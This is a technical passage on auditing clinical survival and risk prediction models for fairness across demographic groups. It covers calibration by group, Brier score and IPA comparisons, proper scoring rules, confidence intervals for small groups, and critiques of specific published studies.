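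Foryciarz and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness here, because they arise even from correct decisions. They imagine two types of patient, with risks of 5% and 50%, and a guideline that recommends treatment above 7.5%. A doctor who knows every patient's risk treats only the second type. If this type makes up a fifth of one group and half of another, the doctor treats 12% of the people in the first group who would not have had an event, and 34% of such people in the second. These false positive rates differ almost threefold even though every decision follows the guideline.

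This argument assumes that the same threshold is right for every group. If a drug works less well or causes more harm in one group, using that threshold would be unfair to its members even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

The guideline's 2026 revision shows how closely a treatment threshold depends on the risk model. It replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, recommends drug treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and considers it reasonable from 3% (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the old equations (Guideline Central, *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, 2026), so keeping the 7.5% threshold would have been equivalent to requiring 12.5% to 15% under the old equations. Miscalibration within a group would still shift the effective threshold under the new guideline. If PREVENT's predictions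 for a group were 0.6 times the true risk, the 5% threshold would correspond to a true risk of 8.3%.

### A model for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients alike. The study used the health records of 6,940 adults treated at a Pennsylvania hospital system. Its model is a logistic regression, which predicts only whether an event happens within three years, but the same questions about calibration apply to it as to a survival model.

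The model ranked risk slightly more accurately among Black patients than among White patients, with C-indexes of 0.712 and 0.689, but its calibration was worst for Black patients. Their ICI was 0.015, compared with 0.008 to 0.012 in the other groups, so their predicted risks were further from the observed risks on average. Harris and colleagues attribute this to the variety of patients within a large group.

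Neither gap is strong evidence of unfairness. The confidence intervals for the C-index overlap. Black patients' higher ICI may reflect their higher risk, because 35.9% of them had an event, compared with 20.7% of White patients. An average error of 1.5 percentage points is about 4% of the Black patients' event rate, and an error of 0.8 to 1.2 points would be 4% to 6% of the White patients' rate.

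The O/E ratios are weaker evidence of calibration than they look. When a logistic regression includes a term for a group, its predicted events for that group add up to the observed number in the data used to fit it. This model has terms for sex and for Black race, and Harris and colleagues calculated the group ratios on the same patients they used to fit it, so ratios of 1.00 for women, men and Black patients were guaranteed. White patients make up 86% of non-Black patients, so their ratio could not differ much from 1.00. Only a test on new patients could show whether the model is calibrated for each group.

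The reported overall ratio of 0.985 is hard to reconcile with the ratios for women and men, which are both 1.00, because an overall ratio must lie between the two. Harris and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The guarantee does not cover groups without their own term. For the 261 people who used both drugs, the O/E ratio was 1.21 and the ICI was 0.036, although Harris and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals were very wide. (They describe a ratio above 1 as overprediction in their methods section, but correctly treat 1.21 as underprediction in their results.) The model has a term for using only cocaine, so the total numbers of predicted and observed events must match across everyone else combined. Slight overprediction for people who used only methamphetamine therefore had to offset the underprediction for those who used both drugs.

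Harris and colleagues selected patients in a way that inflates the observed risk. They kept people who had an event within three years or who visited the hospital system after three years. Someone who had a stroke in year 1 and then left stayed in the data, but someone who left in year 1 without an event did not. The model learns the inflated risk, so its predictions match the observations even though both are too high. If Black and White patients left at different rates, the inflation would also differ between them, and none of the calibration measures would detect this difference.

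Harris and colleagues defend using race as a predictor on grounds of calibration. They estimate that removing it would lower the predicted risk of a Black patient at average risk by about 3 percentage points, assuming the rest of the model stays the same. If they refitted the model without race, the other terms would absorb part of this difference, but the model would still underpredict risk for the group with the higher event rate.

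### The "fair calibration" test

Some researchers reduce calibration by group to a single verdict. Zhang and Weiss call a model "fair calibrated" if every group passes their goodness-of-fit test, which compares predictions with Kaplan-Meier estimates in tenths of predicted risk. The test statistic, named after the statisticians Hosmer and Lemeshow, is

HL = Σ over tenths (KMᵢ − pᵢ)² · nᵢ / [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

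Here KMᵢ is the Kaplan-Meier estimate in tenth i, pᵢ is the average prediction and nᵢ is the number of patients. A group passes if the p-value is at least 0.05.

The statistic grows in proportion to the number of patients, so a model with the same error can fail the test in a large group and pass it in a small one. Suppose a group is divided into tenths, and in each tenth the model predicts a 14% risk for every patient but 10% have the event. The statistic is 26.6 with 2,000 patients, a clear fail, and 2.7 with 200, an easy pass. A pass in a small group may therefore mean only that the test had too little data to detect the error. In a very large group, the test can reject a model over errors too small to affect anyone's treatment.

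A model that fails can still earn the "fair calibrated" label if its errors are similar across groups, even when it is badly wrong for everyone. Zhang and Weiss compare the errors of each pair of groups with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction, and require a p-value above 0.5. This threshold is also a problem, because when two groups truly have the same errors, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of such comparisons would fail by chance.

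Zhang and Weiss applied the test to six models on four data sets. For one of these, SUPPORT, they split 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients by sex. An ordinary Cox model, a random survival forest and a neural network all failed. Their own method, a survival forest designed to also reduce concordance imparity, passed, as did the group-fair Cox model of Keya and colleagues. Each model got the same result on all four data sets, even though one set had only 432 people, all released prisoners. With five-fold cross-validation, each test set there had about 86 people, or fewer than nine per tenth before splitting by race, which is too few for either a pass or a failure to be reliable.

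A pass or fail result on a calibration test doesn't show the size or direction of the error, which determine its effect on treatment. A clinic would learn more from a group's observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio and calibration curve, with confidence intervals.

### KM-Fair and the prediction of Alzheimer's disease

Thrasher and colleagues rejected the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic because it depends on the number of observations, and proposed KM-Fair instead. They calculate KM-Cal for each group 1,000 times on random subsets of its members, then subtract one group's values from the other's and take the 95% interval of the differences. If the interval includes zero, the KM-Fair score is 0. Otherwise it is −1 or 1, depending on which group the model is better calibrated for. They describe a model as "biased toward" the group whose observed curve it matches more closely.

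One study tested five neural networks that predict when a person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The data came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, a US research collection covering about 55,000 patients. As measured by KM-Fair, calibration was generally better for the racial and education groups with the most patients. All five models were better calibrated for White and Black patients than for smaller racial groups, and for people with bachelor's degrees than for smaller education groups. Three were also better calibrated for men, although the numbers of men and women were fairly similar.

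One of those three ranked men and women almost equally well, with a concordance difference of 2.1 percentage points, the smallest of the five models. However, its average predicted curve fitted men better than women.

Part of the apparent advantage of large groups may come from the measure itself. A small group's Kaplan-Meier curve is noisier, and drawing random subsets adds more noise. This noise tends to raise the divergence from the predicted curve, so even a model that is equally well calibrated for every group would tend to score worse in small ones. Comparing random subsets of the same size from each group would reduce this bias. Like a p-value, a score of −1, 0 or 1 also does not show the size of the difference or whether the model overstates or understates risk in the group with worse calibration.

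The outcomes are also uncertain, because only an autopsy can confirm Alzheimer's disease and some patients' diagnoses changed between visits. Thrasher and colleagues acknowledge that differences between groups could partly reflect diagnostic errors or differences in who dropped out of the study.

They also retrained the models without race as an input. The largest difference in concordance between racial groups fell by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points in four models and hardly changed in the fifth. KM-Cal for the whole population changed by less than 0.01 in every model. This pooled value does not show whether calibration improved for any racial group, because gains in one group could have offset losses in another.

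## The Brier score and other error measures by group

The Brier score compares each patient's predicted risk with what happened. Lower is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it. Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, recommend it partly because it separates useless models from harmful ones. Suppose half of all patients have the event. One model predicts 50% for everyone, another predicts a random value between 0 and 100% for each patient, and a third randomly predicts either 0 or 100%. All three have an expected C-index of 0.5, but their expected Brier scores are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50. The score also depends on how common the event is, so it is hard to compare between demographic groups.

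### Squared error and log-likelihood

At a fixed time t, the Brier score for n patients is

BS(t) = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · [yᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t)]².

Here pᵢ(t) is patient i's predicted risk by time t, and yᵢ(t) is 1 if the patient had the event by then and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ corrects for censoring. It is 1/G(tᵢ) for a patient who had the event at time tᵢ ≤ t, 1/G(t) for a patient still event-free at t, and 0 for a patient censored before t, where G(t) is again the probability of remaining under observation beyond time t.

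In the six-patient heart-failure cohort at five years, patient A has a weight of 1, B has 0 and the others have 1.25. The squared errors are 0.017 for A, 0.130 each for C and D, and 0.160 each for E and F. The weighted sum is 0.741, so the Brier score is 0.741/6, or 0.123.

The integrated Brier score averages BS(t) from the start of follow-up to a chosen limit τ:

IBS = (1/τ) · ∫₀^τ BS(t) dt.

The censored log-likelihood needs no weights. A patient who has the event at time t contributes log f(t), where f is the predicted density of event times, and a patient who leaves at time t contributes log S(t). Analysts often reverse the sign so that lower is better, and call the result the log-loss. If a model predicts a constant hazard of 0.2 per year, a patient who dies at year 3 adds 2.21 to the log-loss, and a patient who leaves at year 2 adds 0.40.

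A group that loses more patients to follow-up therefore tends to have a lower log-loss. If the hazard is 0.2 for everyone, the correct model has an average log-loss of 2.61 in a group with complete follow-up and 1.30 in a group where half the patients leave before the event. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, saw the same pattern in simulations and advise against comparing raw log-losses between data sets with different censoring rates, and this advice applies equally to demographic groups.

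The log-loss also depends on how finely a model divides time, because many models predict survival only at certain times and the analyst has to estimate the density in between. When Zobolas and colleagues kept only 2% of the time points, a random survival forest's log-loss fell from 3.07 to 2.50, although the model had not changed. Comparing log-loss between groups therefore requires using the same time points for every group.

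### When the correct model gets the best score

A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a worse one. For a patient with true risk p and predicted risk q, the expected Brier score with complete follow-up is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The average absolute error is not strictly proper. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, the correct prediction of 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a prediction of zero has 0.30.

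*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Brier score with ordinary Kaplan-Meier weights is proper if censoring is independent of patients' characteristics, but may not be otherwise. It gives an example in which a false model scores better (0.204) than the true one (0.220).

Group membership alone can cause this problem. In the earlier example of groups P and Q, the true five-year risk was 40% in both groups, and only Q lost patients to follow-up. With pooled weights, predicting 40% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.240 across all 200 patients. Predicting 45% in Q and 37% in P is wrong for both groups but scores better, at 0.238. A developer who selected models by this score would choose the one that predicts different risks for two groups with the same true risk.

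Pooled weights also make the score depend on whether a program divides by the number of patients or by the total weight, because the weights in each group do not add up to its number of patients. Dividing by the total weight gives the correct model's earlier scores of 0.251 in Q and 0.234 in P, while dividing by the number of patients gives 0.184 and 0.296. The two methods agree when the weights are estimated within each group.

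If censoring depends on other characteristics as well, the weights need a model of censoring. Rindt and colleagues point out that this is circular, because someone must choose the best censoring model before scoring the survival models. The censoring-free form of the log-likelihood avoids this problem. They prove that it is proper whenever event and censoring times are independent given the patient's characteristics, a weaker requirement. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves a similar result for models that predict survival on a grid of times, under certain conditions on the grid.

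Zobolas and colleagues prove that both Brier scores and the log-loss are strictly proper under independent censoring if every patient has the event or leaves the study before follow-up ends. If some patients remain under observation without the event when follow-up ends, the authors find that predictions that understate survival get the best Brier score. However, their derivation omits those patients from the average, and counting them as event-free removes the bias.

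It is easy to leave survivors out of the Brier score by mistake. Suppose a study follows 100 patients for exactly five years, and 60 are alive at the end. If a program computes the score at five years and counts patients as event-free only when their follow-up exceeds five years, it gives these 60 survivors no weight. A model that predicts certain death for everyone then gets a perfect score of zero. Setting the horizon slightly before the end of follow-up prevents this.

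### Groups with different event rates

The term p(1 − p) in the expected score remains even when the prediction is exactly right. If everyone in a group has a 5% risk, predicting 5% for all of them scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If everyone has a 30% risk, predicting 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Raw scores therefore make a model look better in groups where the event is rare.

Suppose a model scores 0.045 in a group with a 5% event rate and 0.17 in a group with a 30% event rate. The low-risk group seems far better served. Kattan and Gerds instead divide the score by that of a baseline with no predictors, which gives everyone the Kaplan-Meier risk, and they call the result the index of prediction accuracy (IPA):

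IPA = 1 − BS(model) / BS(baseline).

The IPA is 100% for perfect predictions, 0% for the baseline of predicting the average risk for everyone, and negative for a model that does worse than this baseline. In the low-risk group, the IPA is 1 − 0.045/0.0475, or about 5%. In the high-risk group, it is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 19%. The model therefore does better in the high-risk group by IPA, although its Brier score is better in the low-risk group.

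These low percentages are not unusual. Kattan and Gerds tested a Cox model with seven predictors on 80 men under surveillance for prostate cancer. Its three-year Brier score was 0.214 and the baseline's was 0.236, which gives an IPA of 9.2%. Researchers still use the index, for example to compare five-year predictions in *Poisson Super Learning For Survival And Competing Risks* (2026).

Scaling does not make the groups fully comparable, though. A model's highest expected IPA is the variance of the patients' true risks divided by p(1 − p), where p is the group's event rate. Suppose half the patients in each group have four times the risk of the other half, with risks of 2% and 8% in the low-risk group and 12% and 48% in the high-risk group. A model that predicts every patient's risk exactly would have an IPA of 1.9% in the low-risk group and 15.4% in the high-risk group. The gap between 5%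 and 19% could therefore arise even if the model were equally good in both groups.

*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) considers the scaled score useful for comparisons across different event rates, but Kattan and Gerds warn that it cannot easily be compared across populations. The calculation above supports their warning. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) requires measures for comparing groups to be largely unaffected by event rates. Neither the raw nor the scaled score meets this requirement.

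Equal event rates do not make Brier scores comparable between groups either. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares three populations in which half the people have the event. If everyone's risk is 50%, perfect predictions have an expected score of 0.25. The expected score falls to 0.17 if risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and to 0 if every risk is either 0 or 100%. As with the C-index, any model will appear to perform poorly in a group whose members have similar risks.

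### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can come from the group itself or from the whole population. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the pooled event rate is 17.5%. Predicting 17.5% for everyone scores 0.063 in the low-risk group and 0.226 in the high-risk group. Using this baseline reverses the ranking of the two groups again.

| Measure | Group with 5% event rate | Group with 30% event rate | Group that looks better served |
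|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.045 | 0.17 | 5% group |
| IPA, own baseline | 5% | 19% | 30% group |
| IPA, pooled baseline | 29% | 25% | 5% group |

With a pooled baseline, a model's IPA includes the improvement from predicting that one group has a higher average risk than the other. This makes sense if doctors would otherwise apply the population average to everyone, but it also makes each group's result depend on the size of the other groups. If the low-risk group were only 10% of the population, its IPA would rise to 54% without any change in its members' predictions or outcomes. The group's own baseline is usually better for a fairness audit, because it shows whether the model's predictions for members of a group are more accurate than the group's average risk.

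IPA also depends on which data are used to estimate the baseline. Kattan and Gerds use the validation data, but *Accelerated and interpretable oblique random survival forests* (2022) uses the training data. If the 30% group had an event rate of 20% in the training data, the baseline would score 0.22 instead of 0.21, and the model's IPA would rise from 19% to 23%. A baseline from the validation data makes a model look worse in small groups, because the baseline is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on. For 20 patients with a true risk of 30%, the baseline's expected score is about 0.20, so a model that correctly predicts 30% would seem about 5% worse than the baseline.

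Dividing by a baseline does not work well for the log-loss because the result depends on the unit of time. Measuring time in months instead of years adds 2.48 to the log-loss for every observed event, for both the model and the baseline. This changes the percentage improvement but not the difference between the two losses. The difference is therefore safer, although it still depends on how many events each group's data contain. Sonabend and colleagues use the percentage for both the log-loss and the Brier score in their experiment with artificially biased data.

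### Equal scores from different faults

Like the integrated calibration index, the Brier score does not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Suppose every patient in groups R and S has a true risk of 10%, and the model predicts 14% for everyone in R and 6% for everyone in S. The score is 0.0916 in both groups. Correct predictions would score 0.09, so an error of four percentage points raises the score by only 0.0016.

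Two groups can also have the same Brier score when the model ranks patients poorly in one and is poorly calibrated in the other. Suppose each group has an event rate of 20%. In the first, the model predicts 20% for everyone, so it is calibrated on average but cannot rank patients. In the second, half the patients have a true risk of 5% and half have 35%, but the model predicts 20% and 50%. It ranks these patients well, with an AUC of 0.73, but overstates every risk by 15 percentage points. Both groups have a Brier score of 0.16. The model needs better predictors for the first group, but only simple recalibration for the second.

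In *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, a Cox model for kidney transplants had a lower Brier score for women (0.217) than for men (0.225). Its average error was also closer to zero for women (−0.013) than for men (−0.047), but the model had a lower C-index for women (0.582) than for men (0.627). Among racial groups, Asian patients had the lowest Brier score (0.202), compared with 0.215 for White patients, but their average error was farther from zero (0.057, compared with −0.040). Differences in event rates or case mix may explain why the two measures rank Asian and White patients differently.

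A lower Brier score may not mean better care. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two models, each with an AUC of 0.75, for a disease that affects 20% of patients. One overestimates risk and scores 0.171, and the other underestimates it and scores 0.154. If missing the disease is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily, doctors might treat patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%. At that threshold, the overestimating model has the higher net benefit, 0.158 compared with 0.148. If these were one model's results in two groups, the group whose risk was underestimated would have the better Brier score but the lower net benefit.

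The Brier score and log-loss are both proper scoring rules, but Matos and colleagues advise caution with gaps between groups in either measure because such gaps are hard to interpret. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, leave the Brier score out of the measures they consider essential for yes/no outcomes. They recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

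### The integration limit and late follow-up

The integrated Brier score depends heavily on the length of the period it averages over. In a group with a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, correct predictions have a score of 0.082 over two years and 0.200 over ten. The score is lower over two years because few patients have had the event by then.

Zobolas and colleagues suggest ending the evaluation at the 80th to 90th percentile of observed follow-up times, because late scores depend on a few patients with large weights. This rule would produce different limits if it were applied to each group separately. In two of their simulated data sets, event times followed the same distribution, but the 90th percentile was 6.19 with 24% of patients censored and 3.35 with 64% censored. All groups need the same limit, as with Uno's C-index, and the safest choice is the earliest of the groups' separate limits.

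The integrated Brier score, which averages over time, is more stable than the score at a single time. Zobolas and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, each comparing true survival curves with wrong ones in 1,000 different settings. With 100 patients per setting, the wrong curves had a significantly better average Brier score at a late time point in 3.2% of simulations, and a significantly better average integrated score in only 0.03%. The researchers advise against using the score at a single time, especially a late one. But for a ten-year risk tool, an average over all ten years includes many predictions that doctors never use. The score at ten years is more relevant if enough patients in every group remain under observation beyond that point.

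### The pooled score

When the censoring weights are estimated within each group, the pooled Brier score is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by their numbers of patients. If the group with a 5% event rate makes up 10% of the population, the pooled score is 0.1 × 0.045 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.1575. If the model became no better than the baseline for this group, the group's score would rise to 0.0475, but the pooled score would rise by only 0.00025. The rise is this small because the group has a low event rate as well as a small share of the patients.

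The pooled IPA can also be higher than the IPA in every group. The pooled event rate in this example is 27.5%, so the pooled baseline has a Brier score of 0.199. The model's pooled IPA is 21%, but its IPA within the groups is only 5% and 19%. Part of the pooled improvement comes from telling the two groups apart, which does not help distinguish patients within either group.

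## Confidence intervals when a group is small

Chance alone can produce a large gap between two groups if one of them is small. An audit therefore needs to show how precise each group's value is and how precise the gap is.

### Events matter more than patients

The precision of a C-index depends mainly on how many patients had the event. A formula by the biostatistician James Hanley and the radiologist Barbara McNeil shows why. It was made for the AUC, but it also approximates the C-index when events are rare, because nearly every comparable pair then matches a patient who had the event with one who did not. With D patients who had the event, N who did not, and a concordance of C, the squared standard error is

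SE² = [C(1 − C) + (D − 1)(C/(2 − C) − C²) + (N − 1)(2C²/(1 + C) − C²)] / (D · N).

The table applies it to a concordance of 0.75.

| Patients with the event | Patients without | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.064 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.063 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 220 | 0.024 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

Adding 3,600 event-free patients to the first group barely changes the standard error. The third group has as many patients as the first, but ten times as many events, and its standard error is less than half as large. (The third row is only rough for a C-index, because many pairs would then match two patients who both had the event.)

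Each patient with an event contributes one number, the share of event-free patients whom the model ranked at lower risk. The concordance is the average of these numbers. Adding event-free patients makes each number more precise, but a group with 20 events still has only 20 numbers to average. When event-free patients are plentiful, the standard error at C = 0.75 is about 0.28 divided by the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many events.

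The confidence interval for the O/E ratio also widens when a group has few events. If events are rare, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of observed events. A ratio of 1.00 has a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.55 with 20 events and 0.92 to 1.09 with 500. With 20 events, a ratio of 1.00 is therefore compatible with a model that overstates the group's risk by half or understates it by a third.

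### The jackknife and the bootstrap

The formula assumes a particular spread of risk scores and ignores censoring, so analysts usually estimate the standard error from the data instead. The jackknife leaves out one patient at a time and recalculates the C-index. If C₍₋ᵢ₎ is the value without patient i and C̄ is the average of these n values, then

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n · Σ (C₍₋ᵢ₎ − C̄)² ].

In the earlier five-patient example, the C-index was 6/7, or 0.857. Leaving out patients 1 to 5 one at a time gives 0.667, 0.833, 1, 1 and 0.75. These values give a standard error of 0.267, and the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.33 to 1.38, although a C-index cannot be above 1.

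The jackknife can also give a standard error that is too small. In the heart-failure cohort, the three patients over 70 (A, B and C) form two comparable pairs, and the model ordered both correctly, for a concordance of 1.0. Leaving out B or C still gives 1.0, but leaving out A leaves no comparable pair, so concordance is undefined. An analyst who skips the undefined value gets a standard error of zero.

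The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the group's patients, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the C-index, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the limits of a 95% interval. Any censoring weights used in the index also need recalculating in every resample.

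Resampling should be by patient, not by pair, because pairs that share a patient are not independent. The group with 20 events and 400 event-free patients has 8,000 pairs of a patient with an event and a patient without one. If these pairs were independent, the standard error for a concordance of 0.75 would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8,000), or 0.005. But each patient with an event appears in 400 pairs, and the model can rank most of those pairs wrongly if it badly misjudges that patient's risk. The true standard error is 0.064, about 13 times as large.

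The bootstrap is also unreliable when events are few. In a group of 60 patients with three events, about 5% of resamples contain no events, so their C-index is undefined. Many others contain one event patient several times and omit the other two. The bootstrap can only resample observed patients, so if the model happened to rank all three event patients above everyone else, every usable resample would give a C-index of 1.0 and the interval would have zero width.

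In *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning*, Khatibi (2026) applied the bootstrap to a group close to this limit. The study predicted death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis and tested the model on 380 patients. Of the 63 patients aged 40 to 50, 11 (17.5%) died. The model's AUC for this group was 0.969, with a bootstrap interval of 0.923 to 1.000.

With 11 deaths among 63 patients, the lower limit of the confidence interval is 0.92, 0.90 or 0.73, depending on the method. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.037, so the usual interval would run from 0.90 to 1.04. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale gives a range of 0.73 to 0.997, which stays below 1 but is wider.

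The calibration slope was 0.233 in the youngest group, compared with 0.291, 0.327 and 0.348 in the three older groups. Khatibi gives no confidence interval for the youngest group's slope. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance, but the low slopes overall probably are not, because the slope for all 380 patients was only 0.305. Predictions were far too extreme in every age group, but the paper describes this as mild overconfidence and reports no major disparity between age groups.

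The slopes may also be partly an artifact of how Khatibi recalibrated the predictions. Isotonic regression fits a step function to the data and often returns risks of exactly 0% or 100%. These have infinite log-odds, so a program has to replace them with an arbitrary limit, which affects the slope. The ranking results also have a problem, because the paper gives the same type of model an overall AUROC of 0.925 in one place and 0.967 in another.

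### An interval for the gap

A fairness audit needs an interval for the difference between groups. If no patient belongs to both groups and each C-index uses only pairs within its group, the standard error of the gap is

SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

For the groups with 20 and 500 events, this is 0.065, compared with 0.064 for the smaller group alone. Collecting more data on the larger group would therefore barely make the comparison more precise.

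The bootstrap version resamples each group separately, subtracts one group's C-index from the other's each time, and takes percentiles of the differences. For measures that include mixed pairs, such as gCI, the analyst has to resample the whole population and recalculate both groups' values from the same resample, because both values depend on some of the same patients.

A confidence interval for the difference between two groups' C-indices is a better way to compare them than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. For example, if two groups have C-indices of 0.70 and 0.79, each with a standard error of 0.03, their 95% intervals are 0.64 to 0.76 and 0.73 to 0.85, which overlap. But the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.173, which excludes zero. With these standard errors, a difference above 0.083 is statistically significant, but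 the separate intervals overlap until the difference exceeds 0.118.

A model may serve groups unequally even when the confidence interval for the gap between them includes zero. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) tested a Cox survival model on 251 patients from Chicago with advanced lung cancer who received immunotherapy, using 1,000 bootstrap resamples to check for parity in the C-index. The C-index was 0.68 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, and the difference was not significant.

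The test had little chance of detecting a C-index gap of 0.05. The C-index for all 251 patients was 0.65, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.70, which implies a standard error of about 0.026. Splitting the patients into two equal groups would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the gap, and unequal groups would give a larger one. At best, then, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, which is consistent with equal performance but also with a serious disadvantage for White patients. Prelaj and colleagues treat the Cox result cautiously and call for validation at each site. They are less careful with their yes/no models, which they say performed equally across race and sex in the Chicago data.

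The same caution applies when comparing two models within one group. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) presented MOTOR, a neural network that learned from millions of health records and could be adapted to predict the time to diagnoses such as stroke. They compared it with a random survival forest in each demographic group, scoring both models on the same patients in every resample of the test set. This removes some of the noise, because an unusual resample often affects both models alike.

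| Patients | Share of database | MOTOR's C-statistic minus the forest's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.9% | 0.062 | 0.054 to 0.070 |
| African American | 3.5% | 0.073 | 0.006 to 0.132 |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 1.0% | 0.073 | −0.044 to 0.154 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.3% | −0.022 | −0.209 to 0.171 |

For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, MOTOR could be much worse or much better than the older method. The database had 11,855 stroke cases and 2,815 heart attack cases, and the test set included 15% of patients. If every group had the same rate of cases, the test set would have held about five strokes and one heart attack among these patients.

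Steinberg and colleagues conclude that MOTOR does not reduce performance within sensitive groups, with one statistically insignificant exception. The data for that exception do not support a conclusion in either direction. They are more frank in describing the released model, where they say that their ability to validate it for American Indian and Native Hawaiian patients is poor. The results also do not establish how much MOTOR's performance differs between groups. Its C-statistic was 0.850 for White patients and 0.787 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients, but this gap of 0.063 has no confidence interval because the reported intervals are for differences between models.

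### Showing that a gap is small

To show that two groups are served about equally well, an analyst first has to state a margin, such as 0.05, below which a gap would not matter. An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the margin and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, they do so if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each direction separately at 5%.)

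The groups with 20 and 500 events cannot pass this test, because the 90% interval would run from −0.11 to 0.11 even if their C-indices were identical. An 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero requires a standard error of about 0.017 for the gap. At a concordance of 0.75, that means about 560 events in each of two equal groups. Even if the larger group had unlimited data, the smaller would need about 280 events, or about 5,900 patients at the event rate in the example.

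The analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

### The largest gap among several groups

Audits with more than two groups often report only the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, as concordance imparity does. This difference is never negative, and chance tends to inflate it because the analyst picks the highest and lowest values after seeing them.

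Suppose a model has the same true C-index in six groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The highest and lowest of six independent draws from a normal distribution differ by an average of 2.53 standard deviations. The highest and lowest estimates will therefore differ by an average of 2.53 × 0.03, or 0.076, from sampling error alone. The table lists the expected gap for other numbers of groups.

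| Equally served groups | Expected largest gap | Gap that chance exceeds in 5% of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.134 |
| 30 | 0.123 | 0.159 |

An audit that splits race into more categories will tend to find a larger gap in the same model. An audit can compare the gaps of two models only if it uses the same groups and patients for both.

When group sizes differ, the smallest group tends to rank first or last. If five groups have a standard error of 0.013 and the sixth has 0.064, the sixth ranks last in about 40% of audits and first equally often, even if the model serves all six equally well. Audits will therefore often name the smallest group as the worst served, even when the model serves it no worse than the others.

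An ordinary bootstrap inflates the largest gap between groups further, because resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. For the six equal groups, the average largest gap across resamples would be about 0.11, and no percentile interval could include zero because the gap can't be negative. A better check is to simulate groups with the same standard errors and no true differences, and see how often their largest gap exceeds the observed one.

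In their lung cancer study, Prelaj and colleagues also compared the five centers that supplied their internal test set of 274 patients. One model predicted whether a patient's cancer would shrink or stay stable. Among patients whose cancer did, it correctly identified 96% at a Greek hospital and 63% at one in Milan, with a p-value of 0.037. Five centers make ten possible pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. The researchers did not make this correction, but they describe all their subgroup analyses as hypothesis generating, which seems right for this result.

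### How many patients a validation study needs

Estimating calibration takes even more data than estimating ranking. Riley and colleagues use simulation to find the number of patients needed to estimate the calibration slope with a chosen precision. The analyst specifies the prediction horizon, the spread of the model's linear predictor in the new population, and how events and dropout are distributed over time. A program generates many data sets of a given size in which the model is correct, estimates the slope in each, and averages the standard errors. The analyst repeats this with different sizes until the average reaches the target. Riley and colleagues suggest starting with a target standard error of 0.051, which gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 1.1 around a slope of 1.

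One example is a model that predicts whether blood clots will return within three years, as they did in about 17% of patients. The model had a C-index of 0.69, and 72% of patients left follow-up before three years. Reaching the target precision for the calibration slope would take 14,250 patients, with about 1,430 observed events. At that size, the 95% interval for the C-index was only 0.028 wide, or 0.032 by the Hanley-McNeil formula. A study large enough for the slope is usually large enough for the C-index too, but the reverse is not true.

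Doubling the target to 0.102 reduces the requirement to 3,600 patients and about 365 events. Riley and colleagues consider this sample size acceptable for the clot model because doctors act on risks between about 3% and 20%, where the calibration curve is still fairly precise, but they would not go lower.

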